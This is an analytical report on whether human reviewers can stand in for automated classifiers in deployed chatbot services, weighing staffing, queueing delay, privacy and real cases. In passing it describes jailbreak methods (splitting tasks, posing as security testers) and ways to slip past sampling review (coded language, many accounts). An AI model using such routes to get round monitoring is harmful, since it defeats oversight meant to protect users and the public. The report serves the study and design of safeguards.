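# Whether human review can substitute for missing automated safeguards in deployed language-model systems

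## What are automated safeguards and human review, and what would it mean for one to replace the other?

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic offer theirs through chat apps and an API, a connection that lets other firms build the model into their own products. They train the models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon. Some users try to get around these refusals with jailbreaks, which are inputs written to make a model produce what its safety training or rules forbid. OpenAI calls jailbreaks "an endemic issue for AI models", and no large developer claims to have eliminated them.

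Operators therefore add defences around the model. An automated safeguard is software that blocks, alters or flags inputs or outputs without a person deciding each case. Very often it is a classifier, a model that scores text for harm so the service can block or flag anything above a set score. Human review means a person reads an input, an output, a conversation or a proposed action and decides what to do about it. Some operators have weak or no automated safeguards and rely on reviewers to catch what gets through. Whether reviewers can do this depends on what software and people each do in a running service.

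### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a user tries a jailbreak to get detailed help growing a dangerous virus. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, describes most of the layers of protection that would apply to such a request.

Safety training is the first safeguard, because the developer finishes it before anyone uses the model. It can block a harmful request only by making the model refuse. OpenAI tested this layer on a fixed set of attacks with the other safeguards off. Astra refused 97.3% of the high-risk biology prompts, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 5.8%. The comparison somewhat overstates Astra's advantage, since attacker models had written the prompts specifically to break older models. Even so, 2.7% of the prompts got past Astra's training.

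An input classifier checks the request and can stop an exchange before the model responds. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* lists a warning or a block as the usual results. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a softer option, in which software adds instructions to the model's prompt to steer the reply when a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware. Because an input check can evaluate only the request, it can miss jailbreaks, which disguise what the user is asking for.

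Another kind of classifier can measure the model's activations, the internal numbers that produce the text, while the model is writing. In higher-risk uses of Astra, a suspicious pattern pauses the text being sent to the user. A separate check then blocks the answer or lets it continue.

An output classifier checks what the model has written, so it can catch a harmful answer even if the question looked innocent. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 describes a two-step version. A fast classifier decides only whether the exchange concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model determines which category of threat the answer falls into and whether the user may see it. According to its developer guide, OpenAI may withhold the whole answer to a suspect user until extra checks have finished, so the user sees no text if a check fails. If the check runs while the model is writing, the user may already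 have part of the answer when it is blocked.

Logging does not block any output, but people cannot review past conversations without it. Anthropic advises firms that use its Claude models through Amazon's cloud to turn on storage of prompts and replies. Some business customers of OpenAI instead have contracts under which the company keeps no model output. Software still screens that output for biological and chemical danger in real time, but a human reviewer could not read it later.

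Account-level monitoring can detect misuse that is hard to see in single messages, since a user can split a forbidden job into steps that each look harmless. For some risks, Anthropic uses software that summarises individual exchanges and then analyses the summaries for a pattern across the account. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) notes that offline classifiers can outperform real-time ones because they can run more slowly, with no user waiting for the result. At OpenAI, accounts that pass a risk threshold may go to deeper automated review and, "in certain cases, manual review". The company can then restrict or ban the user, which can prevent further answers but does not undo those already given.

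So human review, in this design, comes at the end. By then the user has usually read the answer.

### Five routes to a human reader

In large services, the most important route to human review is the queue of flagged items. OpenAI describes its queue in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching (which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files) flag conversations and accounts. Trained staff read the flagged activity with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case. A small subset of cases gets a deeper investigation with structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when staff see an imminent and credible risk to others. It made over 200 such referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI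 Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026).

Approval before release is stricter, because the output or action waits until a person approves it. OpenAI describes no such step for ordinary chat replies, but similar steps exist in at least two narrower cases, where software decides what a person has to approve. When monitoring software pauses an Astra agent that may be exceeding its instructions, some products let the user read an explanation and decide whether the agent should resume. And in its 2024 report under the EU's Digital Services Act, OpenAI wrote that when classifiers flag an upload as possible child sexual abuse material, the service temporarily removes it while a moderator reviews it.

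Reviewers can also read a random sample of chats, flagged or not. This catches few offenders, but it lets an operator estimate how much its other checks miss. People can also audit a classifier by checking its decisions for accuracy. OpenAI has human raters do this periodically, and Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* describes regular audits by its enforcement team. Not all reading of chats is for safety, so an operator with hundreds of readers may have very few who are looking for misuse. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that people were reading real ChatGPT conversations to improve the models, and Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, put the number of readers in the hundreds.

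User reports bring in cases that somebody outside the company has noticed. They work better for public posts than for private chats, where usually the only person who sees a successful jailbreak is the one who wanted it. Responses can also be slow. In September 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reported 20 harmful ChatGPT answers through OpenAI's form. It received one reply within two weeks, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. Staff may have read reports that they never answered, but that would not have helped a reporter in real distress.

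Finally, skilled staff investigate a small number of accounts. They start from a suspicion about a user or group, then read earlier activity and connected accounts. OpenAI's investigators search for scams this way. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* quotes the company as looking for "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions", and reports that OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks since it began publishing such cases in February 2024.

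### What counts as a replacement

A safeguard can prevent a harmful output, detect one that has happened, or limit the damage afterwards. People don't distinguish these functions when they say that a service "has human oversight", but whether human review can replace an automated safeguard depends mostly on which functions each performs. An output classifier can prevent a harmful output by withholding instructions for making a virus. A reviewer who finds those instructions in a log has detected the output after it happened, and may limit the damage by banning the account.

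Late detection can still be very useful. OpenAI argued that if GPT-5 gave dangerous help despite its blocks, automated and human enforcement would catch the user before severe harm followed. This is plausible for slow projects. In Anthropic's main threat model for weapons, an amateur needs dozens of answers over weeks or months, so losing access in week two would remove most of the help. Anthropic concedes that its protection is weaker where a small amount of guidance is enough. If a single answer is enough to cause the harm, the user will already have it when a ban comes the next day.

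Human review substitutes for a missing automated safeguard if it does the same job, covers the same traffic, and lets no more harm through. A team that bans users in the morning has not done the job of a filter that would have withheld the text the night before. A team that reads one conversation in 200 is not covering the same traffic. The last condition is the lenient one because it compares review with the safeguard's actual performance, including its misses, so a bad classifier should be fairly easy to replace.

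### The case for people

The argument for substitution is stronger than the list of layers may suggest, and the first reason is context. A message about killing someone may come from a novelist, a frightened relative or a person with a plan, and the words can be nearly the same. OpenAI says it has human reviewers because automated systems may pick up a worrying signal "without fully capturing intent or nuance". If people have to interpret the software's flags, one might reasonably ask whether they could do the work without it.

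Human reviewers can also adapt to new attacks faster than classifiers can be updated. A classifier that misses a new trick will keep missing it until someone changes the classifier, which Anthropic estimates often takes one to ten days, or weeks to months if the attack calls for a new type of defence. A reviewer who spots the trick can warn colleagues within hours. Attackers can also test a filter repeatedly and learn from each block, but they can't practise this way against a reviewer they never interact with.

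Human reviewers can also be held accountable for their decisions, because they can give reasons, hear appeals and lose their jobs. OpenAI reported that in 2024 the violations behind account terminations were typically identified through manual review, and that a human agent handled the appeals. A user who lost an account because a short story was misunderstood has good reason to want a person to hear the appeal.

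These strengths help only when a reviewer already has the right conversation on the screen. An operator who hires more reviewers because of them would still need a way to find those conversations.

### Who chooses what the reviewers read

In large services, software chooses most of what human reviewers see. OpenAI's published list of its methods, *Transparency & content moderation*, states that staff may review "flagged content". The company's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* describes automated systems "supplemented by human oversight", which also places human review after automation. Anthropic similarly suggests that firms building on Claude use internal human review for prompts that software has already marked.

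OpenAI uses fingerprint matching and classifiers to scan uploads for child sexual abuse material. Its *Trust & transparency* page counts 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child sexual exploitation between January and June 2026, or about 700 a day. It is hard to see how human reviewers could find that many cases by looking through what users send.

An operator that removes its automated safeguards therefore loses both the blocking and most of the reviewers' queue. What remains is user reports, random samples and any leads the investigators find themselves. An operator could stop blocking but keep the software that flags content for review. Its reviewers would then still have a queue, but the operator would be relying heavily on an automated safeguard.

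The queue's value can be calculated for a hypothetical service that has 1,000,000 conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful. The service employs 14 reviewers who each read 360 conversations a day, or 5,040 in all. Its classifier flags 90 of the harmful conversations and mistakenly flags 0.4% of the harmless ones.

| Measure | Definition | In the example service |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of all items that are harmful | 100 of 1,000,000, or 0.01% |
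| Recall | Share of harmful items that the check catches | 90 of 100, or 90% |
| False-positive rate | Share of harmless items that the check wrongly marks | About 4,000 of 999,900, or 0.4% |
| Precision | Share of marked items that are in fact harmful | 90 of about 4,090, or 2.2% |

The low precision surprises people who see it for the first time. It follows from the rarity of harm:

precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

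When harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by ten thousand to one, even a small error rate on the harmless ones fills the review queue with false alarms. For the same reason, precision measured on a test set does not carry over to live traffic. OpenAI's reasoning monitor for GPT-5 had a recall of 83.8% and a precision of 64.7% on a deliberately hard test set, after the company had tuned it to catch more even if that meant more false alarms. To match both figures in the example service, the monitor could wrongly flag only about 46 of the 999,900 harmless conversations.

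The queue is still very useful at 2.2% precision. The 14 reviewers can read all 4,090 flagged conversations in a day, including 90 of the 100 harmful ones. Without the classifier, the same reviewers could read 5,040 random conversations a day and would find a harmful one about every two days, even if they recognised every harmful conversation they read.

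## How many people would it take to read what a language model writes?

The number of reviewers a service needs depends on how many items arrive each day, how long one takes to read, and how many hours a reviewer can spend reading:

reviewers = items per day × reading time per item ÷ reading hours per reviewer

In the example service, 1,000,000 conversations a day at 60 seconds each add up to 16,667 hours of reading. A reviewer who reads for six hours of an eight-hour shift gets through 360 conversations, so the service, which has 14 reviewers, would need 2,778 to read everything.

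Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper about patent offices, courts and other institutions that must check what people submit to them, writes the same relation as a limit:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of items, L is the time each one needs, and C is the reading time reviewers have. When V × L exceeds C, either some items go unread or reviewers read each one less carefully. The example service has 84 hours of reading time for a load of 16,667 hours, enough to cover about 0.5% of its traffic.

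### Reading everything

For a small service, it is feasible for people to read everything. A hospital's internal assistant with 2,000 conversations a day would need about six readers on any given day. Since people work five days a week and the service runs for seven, the hospital would have to employ about eight.

ChatGPT is at the other extreme. The latest published figures count users rather than conversations. Cox cites more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, and OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page gives the number of monthly users of ChatGPT's search feature in Europe. If each weekly user had only one conversation a week, ChatGPT would produce about 129 million conversations a day, and actual use is surely much heavier.

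| Service | Conversations a day | Readers on duty | Staff on a five-day week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small internal assistant | 2,000 | 6 | 8 |
| Example service | 1,000,000 | 2,778 | 3,889 |
| ChatGPT, at one conversation per user per week | about 129 million | about 357,000 | about 500,000 |

Reading every conversation would become too expensive well before operators ran out of people to hire. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, with six hours of reading in eight paid hours, each conversation costs about 44 cents to read. For a user who has ten conversations a day, that comes to about $133 a month, several times the revenue from a $20 monthly subscription. But 44 cents a letter may be good value for a bank that uses a model to draft a few hundred letters a day.

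These figures all assume that a reader spends 60 seconds on each conversation, which is probably too low for many of them. An adult reads roughly 240 words of English in a minute. That is enough for a short question and its answer, but a long role-play or coding session can run to thousands of words, and a jailbreak may appear anywhere in it. If the average conversation took three minutes to read, the example service would need 8,333 readers.

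Reviewers also have to do more than read. Naito divides the time per item into triage, judgment and response. Triage means working out what kind of text it is, such as fiction or a real plan, and so which standard applies. Judgment means applying that standard. Response is whatever the reviewer must do next, such as banning an account or writing a referral, and it can take far longer than the reading. Spending ten minutes on each of the roughly 700 child-safety reports that OpenAI makes a day would alone occupy 19 people full time.

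An operator could reduce the number of readers by telling them to read faster. At ten seconds an item, the example service would need only 463 readers, but ten seconds is only enough time to read about 40 words. Naito cites a study of patent examiners, who get less time per application when they are promoted. After promotion they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. Reviewing chats is different work, but the finding suggests that a team under time pressure will approve more and catch less.

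### Reading a random sample

An operator that can't read everything can read a random sample, in which every conversation has the same chance of reaching a reviewer. The example service's 14 reviewers read 5,040 of the 1,000,000 conversations. Suppose they recognise 80% of the harmful ones they read. The chance that they catch any particular harmful conversation is then

(5,040 ÷ 1,000,000) × 0.80 = 0.4%

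With 100 harmful conversations a day, the team catches about 0.4 of them, or two every five days. The others pass unnoticed.

This is hardly a safeguard against someone who needs only one harmful answer, since reviewers never notice 99.6% of such people. To catch half of these answers, reviewers would have to read 625,000 conversations a day, which would take 1,736 people.

Sampling is more likely to catch people who repeatedly misuse the model. If p is the chance of catching one harmful conversation, the chance of catching an account at least once in n such conversations is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

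| Harmful conversations from one account | Chance that reviewers catch at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 4% |
| 50 | 18% |
| 170 | 50% |
| 500 | 87% |

Reviewers will therefore probably catch an account that produces 500 harmful conversations over five weeks. But the chance of a catch doesn't reach 50% until about day 12, when the user has already received harmful answers in about 170 conversations. One catch can still be very useful, because the reviewer can then open the rest of the account's history and find harmful conversations that weren't in the sample.

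The 87% is somewhat too high because it assumes that reviewers have a separate 80% chance of recognising the harm in each harmful conversation they read. A user who writes in a code that reviewers don't understand will probably fool them every time. If reviewers always recognised the harm from 80% of accounts and never recognised it from the other 20%, the chance of catching a 500-conversation account would fall to 74%. A user could also divide the same 500 conversations among ten accounts. Each account would then have only an 18% chance of being detected, so the operator would probably ban one or two and leave the rest running.

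A sample of this size gives a useful but rough estimate of how much harm there is. In 30 days the 14 reviewers would read 151,200 conversations and recognise about 12 harmful ones. That is enough to distinguish a service with 100 harmful conversations a day from one with 1,000, but too few to detect a rise from 100 to 130.

Reviewers would probably catch many more problems if the operator sampled more heavily from new accounts or from conversations that contain certain words. But the software that selects those conversations would itself be a crude automated safeguard.

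### The teams that exist

Few developers publish how many people review conversations for safety. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to report on their moderation, but only very large platforms and search engines must count their moderators by language. OpenAI prepared its 2025 report under the Act's more general articles, and the cover letter gives no number of reviewers. The report also covers different products together, including ChatGPT, a video generator and a developer forum, so a single headcount would reveal little about who reads chats. In its report on Claude.ai, Anthropic notes that the EU's templates do not always suit such a service, and describes content moderation only for the features that fall under the Act.

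The staffing formula applies to each language separately, so a breakdown by language would be useful. Six people can read 2,000 English conversations a day. If the same 2,000 were split evenly among 20 languages, each language would have only 100, less than a third of one reader's day, but the operator would still have to cover every language. With one reader per language, that would take 20 people, most of them idle for much of the shift. The operator could use machine translation instead, but it might lose the slang and hints that reviewers most need to see.

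Public reports suggest that OpenAI has only a small group of safety reviewers. The company said that conversations in which users plan to harm others go to "a small team" that can block accounts, according to heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt*. It gave this explanation after the parents of a teenager who had killed himself blamed ChatGPT in part for his death. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes "a tiny group" that has millions of ChatGPT messages to go through and cannot keep up with the disturbing content.

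Even a fairly large team would struggle to read everything a language model writes. If fifty people each read for six hours a day and spent ten seconds on each message, they would need more than nine working days to get through one million messages.

A headcount also doesn't show what the reviewers are looking for. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes a period when the chatbot was drawing some users into delusions and offering to help plan a suicide. OpenAI had an investigations team at the time, but it looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation. The company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress, so effectively no one was reviewing for those harms, regardless of the team's size.

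Hundreds of contractors read ChatGPT conversations to improve the models. If there were 500 of them and OpenAI moved them all to safety review at 360 conversations a day each, they would read 180,000 a day, or about 0.14% of the 129 million in the low estimate above. They would also need different access. According to Cox, the contractors do not see usernames, which protects users but means that a contractor who notices something alarming can't tell whether the same person did it the day before.

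### When the volume grows

Naito's main result is that if the reading load grows by a fixed percentage each year and the operator adds a fixed number of reviewers each year, the load always eventually exceeds what the team can read. The small service's six reviewers can read 2,160 conversations a day, 8% more than they receive. If traffic grew by 30% a year, they would fall behind in about three and a half months. Doubling the team to twelve would delay this by only 2.6 years.

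A growing business can hire more reviewers, and in Naito's model they keep up indefinitely if their capacity grows by at least the same percentage as the load. A service that earns well over 44 cents on each conversation could plausibly hire that fast, but a free chatbot could not. The growth rates are assumed, not measured, so the model can't predict when any particular operator will run out of reviewers. It does show why Naito prefers to limit what comes in. For a chat service, that would mean capping how many conversations each user can have, which few commercial operators would welcome.

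Software companies usually have a colleague check each code change before it goes into the product, so they offer a real case of human review under rapid growth. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI tools to double their output, measured by the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, that each engineer got accepted. Ten months later they had roughly done so. The average active developer proposed 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The changes had also become larger, but the share that undid earlier changes, a common sign of mistakes, did not rise.

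People kept reviewing as output doubled, and there were no obvious failures. The review records are less encouraging about whether review can keep pace.

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes that software reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

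The total number of changes grew 3.1-fold, partly because more developers were contributing, while the pool of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. People reviewed more changes than before, but most of the additional reviews were approvals without a comment, and the typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month. By a rough calculation from these figures, the number of changes with human comments grew about 1.7-fold, only slightly more than the pool of reviewers, while the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. He et al. conclude that the company coped by letting more changes bypass human reviewers, and that review itself did not speed up.

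A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read it closely. The steady rate of reversals suggests that the company could replace much of its human reading with software without a sudden drop in quality. He and colleagues caution that reversals don't capture hidden defects or code that becomes harder to maintain. An operator could still reasonably take the result as support for automated review, though it is little evidence that people can handle the load by themselves.

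*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI, and this share held steady. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes made with AI. By June 2026, review comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for the others. Reviewers were writing less even about code that showed no trace of AI, perhaps because they had more code to read overall.

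Code is also an easier setting for review than chat. The author of a change is normally a colleague who wants it to work, and if a bad change gets through, tests fail or customers complain, and someone reverses it. A person who has just jailbroken a model has no reason to report it. A chat service could therefore let its review become less thorough in the same way and see no warning in its own figures.

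### Conversations that nobody may read

The staffing formula applies only if reviewers are allowed to read the conversations. Some business traffic is covered by zero data retention terms, under which the developer does not store it, so hiring more reviewers would not help. Suppose these terms covered a fifth of the example service's conversations and harm was spread evenly. Reviewers could not read 20 of the 100 harmful conversations. Even with the reading time of 2,778 reviewers, review at 80% recall would catch only 64 of the other 80. The customer might keep and review its own logs, but it would then have to provide the staff.

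The more harmless conversations reviewers open, the more they intrude on users' privacy. In the example service, reviewers who work from a random sample read about 12,500 conversations for every harmful one they recognise, compared with a few dozen when a classifier picks the conversations. Nearly all of those 12,500 belong to people who have done nothing wrong. Many people use ChatGPT as a therapist or a friend, as Cox notes, and share details they would tell few others. OpenAI tries to remove personal information before its contractors see a conversation, but acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably do not imagine a contractor analysing what they write.

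Removing names, places and dates also makes safety reviewers' decisions worse, because they may need those details to tell a threat from a daydream, but leaving them in exposes far more about innocent users.

A service in Europe that relied on mass reading would have to tell its users. Constantin reports that the EU's top court ruled in 2025 that this duty lies with the company that collects their data. Some users would presumably then go elsewhere, including the few the reviewers most wanted to find.

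OpenAI plans to rely even less on human readers. Its long-term roadmap includes encryption on the user's device that would make ChatGPT messages inaccessible to anyone else, including OpenAI. Fully automated systems would look for safety problems, and only serious cases, such as threats to someone's life, might reach "a small, highly vetted team of human reviewers". Reviewers could not sample conversations at random or browse an account on a hunch, and no one at OpenAI could read a conversation that the software missed.

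## Can a review arrive before the harm is done?

A reviewer who finds the right conversation may still find it too late. Review prevents a harm only if the whole process finishes first:

time to flag + time in the queue + reading time + time to act < time until the harm

Reading is often the shortest delay in human review. A chat model can write a 500-word answer in about ten seconds, and a reviewer needs about two minutes to read it. But first software or a user has to flag the answer, and then it has to wait in a queue. After the review, someone may have to ban an account, call the police or write to a parent, who then has to see the message. The time between the answer and the harm varies even more than these delays, from seconds to months.

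### Harm that an operator can still stop

In October 2026 CCDH's researchers again posed as 13-year-olds. They told ChatGPT that they needed a "final goodbye" note to parents as a fiction exercise for homework, and received it in 57 seconds, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026). A review after the fact could not have kept that note from the user, and it cannot take back a dangerous instruction that the user has already read. The operator can delete the conversation from its servers, but the user may have copied the instruction or may remember it. A late review can only cut off further help, or send the police to someone who has not yet used what they learned.

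Other harms build up over weeks, such as when a chatbot draws a user deeper into a delusion or goes along with a diet that gets stricter each week. If such a harm grows evenly over T days and the operator steps in after d days, the operator prevents 1 − d/T of it. Stepping in after two days prevents 93% of a harm that takes 30 days to build, but only a third of one that takes three days.

Real harms rarely grow at a steady rate, and some that build slowly end suddenly. For *The Duration of the Suicidal Process* (2009), Deisenhammer and colleagues interviewed 82 people after suicide attempts. Nearly half said that ten minutes or less had passed between first thinking of suicide on that occasion and making the attempt. A troubled user may therefore talk to a chatbot for weeks and then give a reviewer only minutes to intervene. The reviewer's best chance is to act during those weeks, when the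 signs are less clear and a false alarm is more likely.

The extra time also helps only if somebody uses it. Fox News describes a case in which internal systems flagged hundreds of messages about self-harm, but the conversations continued. Former safety researchers explained that moderation at the time looked at content after the fact. OpenAI has since added real-time classifiers, with trained reviewers for serious risks.

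### How a queue turns minutes into days

Even a team with enough people to read every flag can be slow. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a simple formula for one reviewer when items arrive at random and reading times vary widely around an average:

average time from arrival to decision = reading time ÷ (1 − share of time busy)

With an average reading time of one minute, the results are:

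| Share of time busy | Items per hour | Average time to a decision | Items that take over an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 48 | 5 minutes | Almost none |
| 95% | 57 | 20 minutes | 5% |
| 99% | 59.4 | 100 minutes | 55% |

If a reviewer can handle 60 items an hour, raising the load from 80% to 95% of capacity adds only nine items an hour, but the average item takes four times as long to get from arrival to completed review. Random arrivals come in clumps, and a reviewer catches up during the quiet spells between them. Someone who is busy 99% of the time has almost none. The idle 20% keeps the queue short, though a manager looking for savings will probably see it as waste.

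Waits are much shorter when a team shares one queue, because one long conversation doesn't hold up everything behind it. With 14 reviewers sharing a queue, the average wait would be about two minutes if they were busy 95% of the time and eight minutes if they were busy 99% of the time. An operator loses much of this advantage if it has to divide the queue by language or type of harm.

The reviewers' schedule can matter more than any of this. The example service's classifier flags about 4,090 conversations a day, and its 14 reviewers can read 5,040, so they are busy 81% of the time. If they spread their shifts around the clock, three or four of them are reading at any moment and a flag is reviewed in a few minutes on average. If they all work the same eight-hour day, flags pile up for 16 hours, the team needs about six hours of each shift to clear them, and the average wait is just over seven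 hours.

If more flags arrive than the team can read, the wait keeps growing. Suppose the service starts to receive 6,000 flags a day, perhaps because its operator has made the classifier more sensitive, and the backlog grows by 960 a day. After 30 days it stands at 28,800, nearly six days' work, and a reviewer who takes the oldest items first is reading conversations from the previous week. Hiring three more people would stop the growth but add so little spare capacity that clearing the backlog would take 240 days, compared with 24 days if the operator hired six.

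The reviewers could instead start with the most urgent flags. That protects the worst cases if the software ranks them correctly, but about 960 of the least urgent flags go unread every day.

### Christchurch, 2019

Facebook had an expedited review process of this kind in March 2019, when a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack live. Facebook's *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (2019) gives the timing.

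The broadcast lasted 17 minutes. Fewer than 200 people watched it live, and none of them reported it. The first user report came 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. Facebook gave priority to reports about suicide in live or recently live video, but the user had chosen a different category, so the report went through a slower procedure. The New Zealand police alerted Facebook, which removed the video within minutes. By then, people had viewed it about 4,000 times.

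Taking down the original video did little good because someone had already posted a link to a copy on the message board 8chan before anyone alerted Facebook. In the next 24 hours Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies, or more than a thousand a minute. Software blocked over 1.2 million of these as people tried to upload them. Facebook removed the other 300,000 or so only after they were on the site, partly because users had re-edited the video or filmed it from a screen, which made it harder for the software to match.

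Facebook's automated detection also failed, missing the live broadcast because, the company said, it had too few similar videos to train on. But once people had identified the video, only software could search for copies fast enough.

A chatbot's harmful answer doesn't spread through the service by itself, so an operator is unlikely to face many copies there. But a private chat has no audience like the nearly 200 people who could have reported the livestream while it was running.

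### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which describes how a group used Claude to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic attributed the campaign to the Chinese state. The attackers jailbroke Claude by dividing the work into innocent-looking tasks and posing as employees of a security firm testing a client's defences. They targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

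Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days working out how far the operation reached. It banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

Claude carried out 80–90% of the campaign, including searching for weaknesses, writing code to exploit them, collecting passwords and sorting stolen data. At the peak it made thousands of requests, often several a second. At two a second, an attacker makes 120 more requests while a reviewer spends one minute reading the first, and 7,200 more if the first waits an hour in a queue. Anthropic wrote that it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained, but that the attackers' cover story had worked long enough for them to start the campaign.

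Banning the first suspicious account at once warns the attackers, who may have others that the operator has not found, but waiting gives them more time to steal data. Anthropic tried to limit both risks by banning accounts while it investigated over the ten days. Its report has no hour-by-hour record, so it is unclear how much the attackers stole after the first detection.

The damage the investigation could repair depended on what the attackers had taken. An organisation that gets a warning can change its passwords and fix the vulnerability, but it cannot get its secrets back. Human investigators helped by connecting accounts and working out who needed a warning. They were much too slow to stop individual requests, and Anthropic responded partly by improving its classifiers and developing earlier detection of autonomous attacks.

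### Alerts to parents, 2025–2026

OpenAI's parental alerts are a more direct test of human speed, because a reviewer checks a flag before the alert is sent and the company has set a deadline. Since September 2025, parents have been able to link their account to a teenager's and receive a warning if the teenager seems to be in danger. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes these warnings as rare, sent when "our system and trained reviewers" detect possible signs of serious self-harm. In August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17, and added alerts about eating disorders.

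Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, said in Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* that full-time employees review all flagged content before the company tells a parent, and that "we aim to notify parents within an hour of the prompt". She told CNN that OpenAI had enough staff to do this. Josh Golin, who runs the child-safety group Fairplay, found that hard to believe and asked how many chats the company flags, how many people review them and how long they spend on each.

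There is good reason to have a person check an alert before it is sent, because it can't be recalled. One test by the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the family-technology nonprofit Common Sense Media, involved a fictional 14-year-old who lives with an abusive father and fears what he will do if ChatGPT contacts him. A false or careless alert to such a parent could cause the harm it was supposed to prevent.

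The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* covers tests before and after the August launch. Its testers used one long-running account in each period and then more than a dozen new ones, on which they acted out crises for a few minutes to an hour. The Center for Countering Digital Harm (CCDH), which took that name in 2026, ran its own test in October. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* (2026) gives the timing of the alerts in that test.

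| Test | Linked teen accounts | What the parent accounts received |
|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, November 2025 | Not stated | Alerts after 24 to more than 48 hours, sometimes none |
| Youth AI Safety Institute, July–August 2026 | One, with 990 prompts over several weeks | Two alerts, after three hours and three days |
| Youth AI Safety Institute, after the launch | One, with 450 prompts | Two alerts, each within the hour |
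| Youth AI Safety Institute, new accounts | More than a dozen | None |
| CCDH, October 2026 | Four, one per country | First alerts within 15 minutes in the UK and Ireland, none in the US or Canada |

OpenAI disputed the institute's results, saying that most of the testing might have finished before the parental controls were active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). A representative said in Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) that the company checks a parent's identity before linking two accounts, which can take several hours. This delay applies once, when the parent asks for the link, and not to each alert. OpenAI wants to avoid connecting a teenager to the wrong adult, which is a sensible reason for the check.

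This does weaken the test of new accounts, because the institute later found that it had linked some of them for less than the roughly three hours that OpenAI said were necessary. But it had linked others for longer and still received nothing. Short linking times also don't explain CCDH's results, since its researchers left every linked account alone for at least a day before they started. Brinsa reports that they then kept checking the American and Canadian parents' inboxes for at least five days after the test. OpenAI replied that it was reviewing those findings, and objected that CCDH doesn't apply its method consistently across AI products. That is a fair complaint about a ranking of chatbots, but it doesn't explain why both parents' inboxes stayed empty.

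Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) reports CCDH's claim that ChatGPT failed to alert parents in almost all cases. That is true of the conversations, but it puts the result rather strongly, because two of the four parents got at least one warning, and one may be enough for a parent to start asking questions. A third of CCDH's prompts concerned drugs and alcohol, which OpenAI had not listed among the subjects of its alerts. The lack of alerts about eating disorders is harder to excuse, since OpenAI had announced those alerts two months earlier.

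The speed of the alerts that did arrive is encouraging for human review. In late 2025 a parent might wait two days for an alert. After the August launch, the timed first alerts came within an hour, and two of them within 15 minutes, including the time for a human decision. The Youth AI Safety Institute notes that some mental-health apps for teenagers phone a parent within 15 minutes of the first disclosure, so OpenAI's fastest alerts were about as fast.

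Missing alerts were the larger problem by then. Outsiders can't tell whether the software failed to flag those conversations, a reviewer read them and decided against an alert, or they got stuck in between. The institute suspects the software. It received alerts only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, and concluded that the system responds more to an account's history than to how serious a message is. CCDH's British and Irish alerts don't fit that theory very well, because they came within minutes of the first questions about suicide on accounts only days old. Both tests covered too few accounts for outsiders to settle the matter. But if the institute is right, a larger review team would not have helped these teenagers, because their conversations never reached it.

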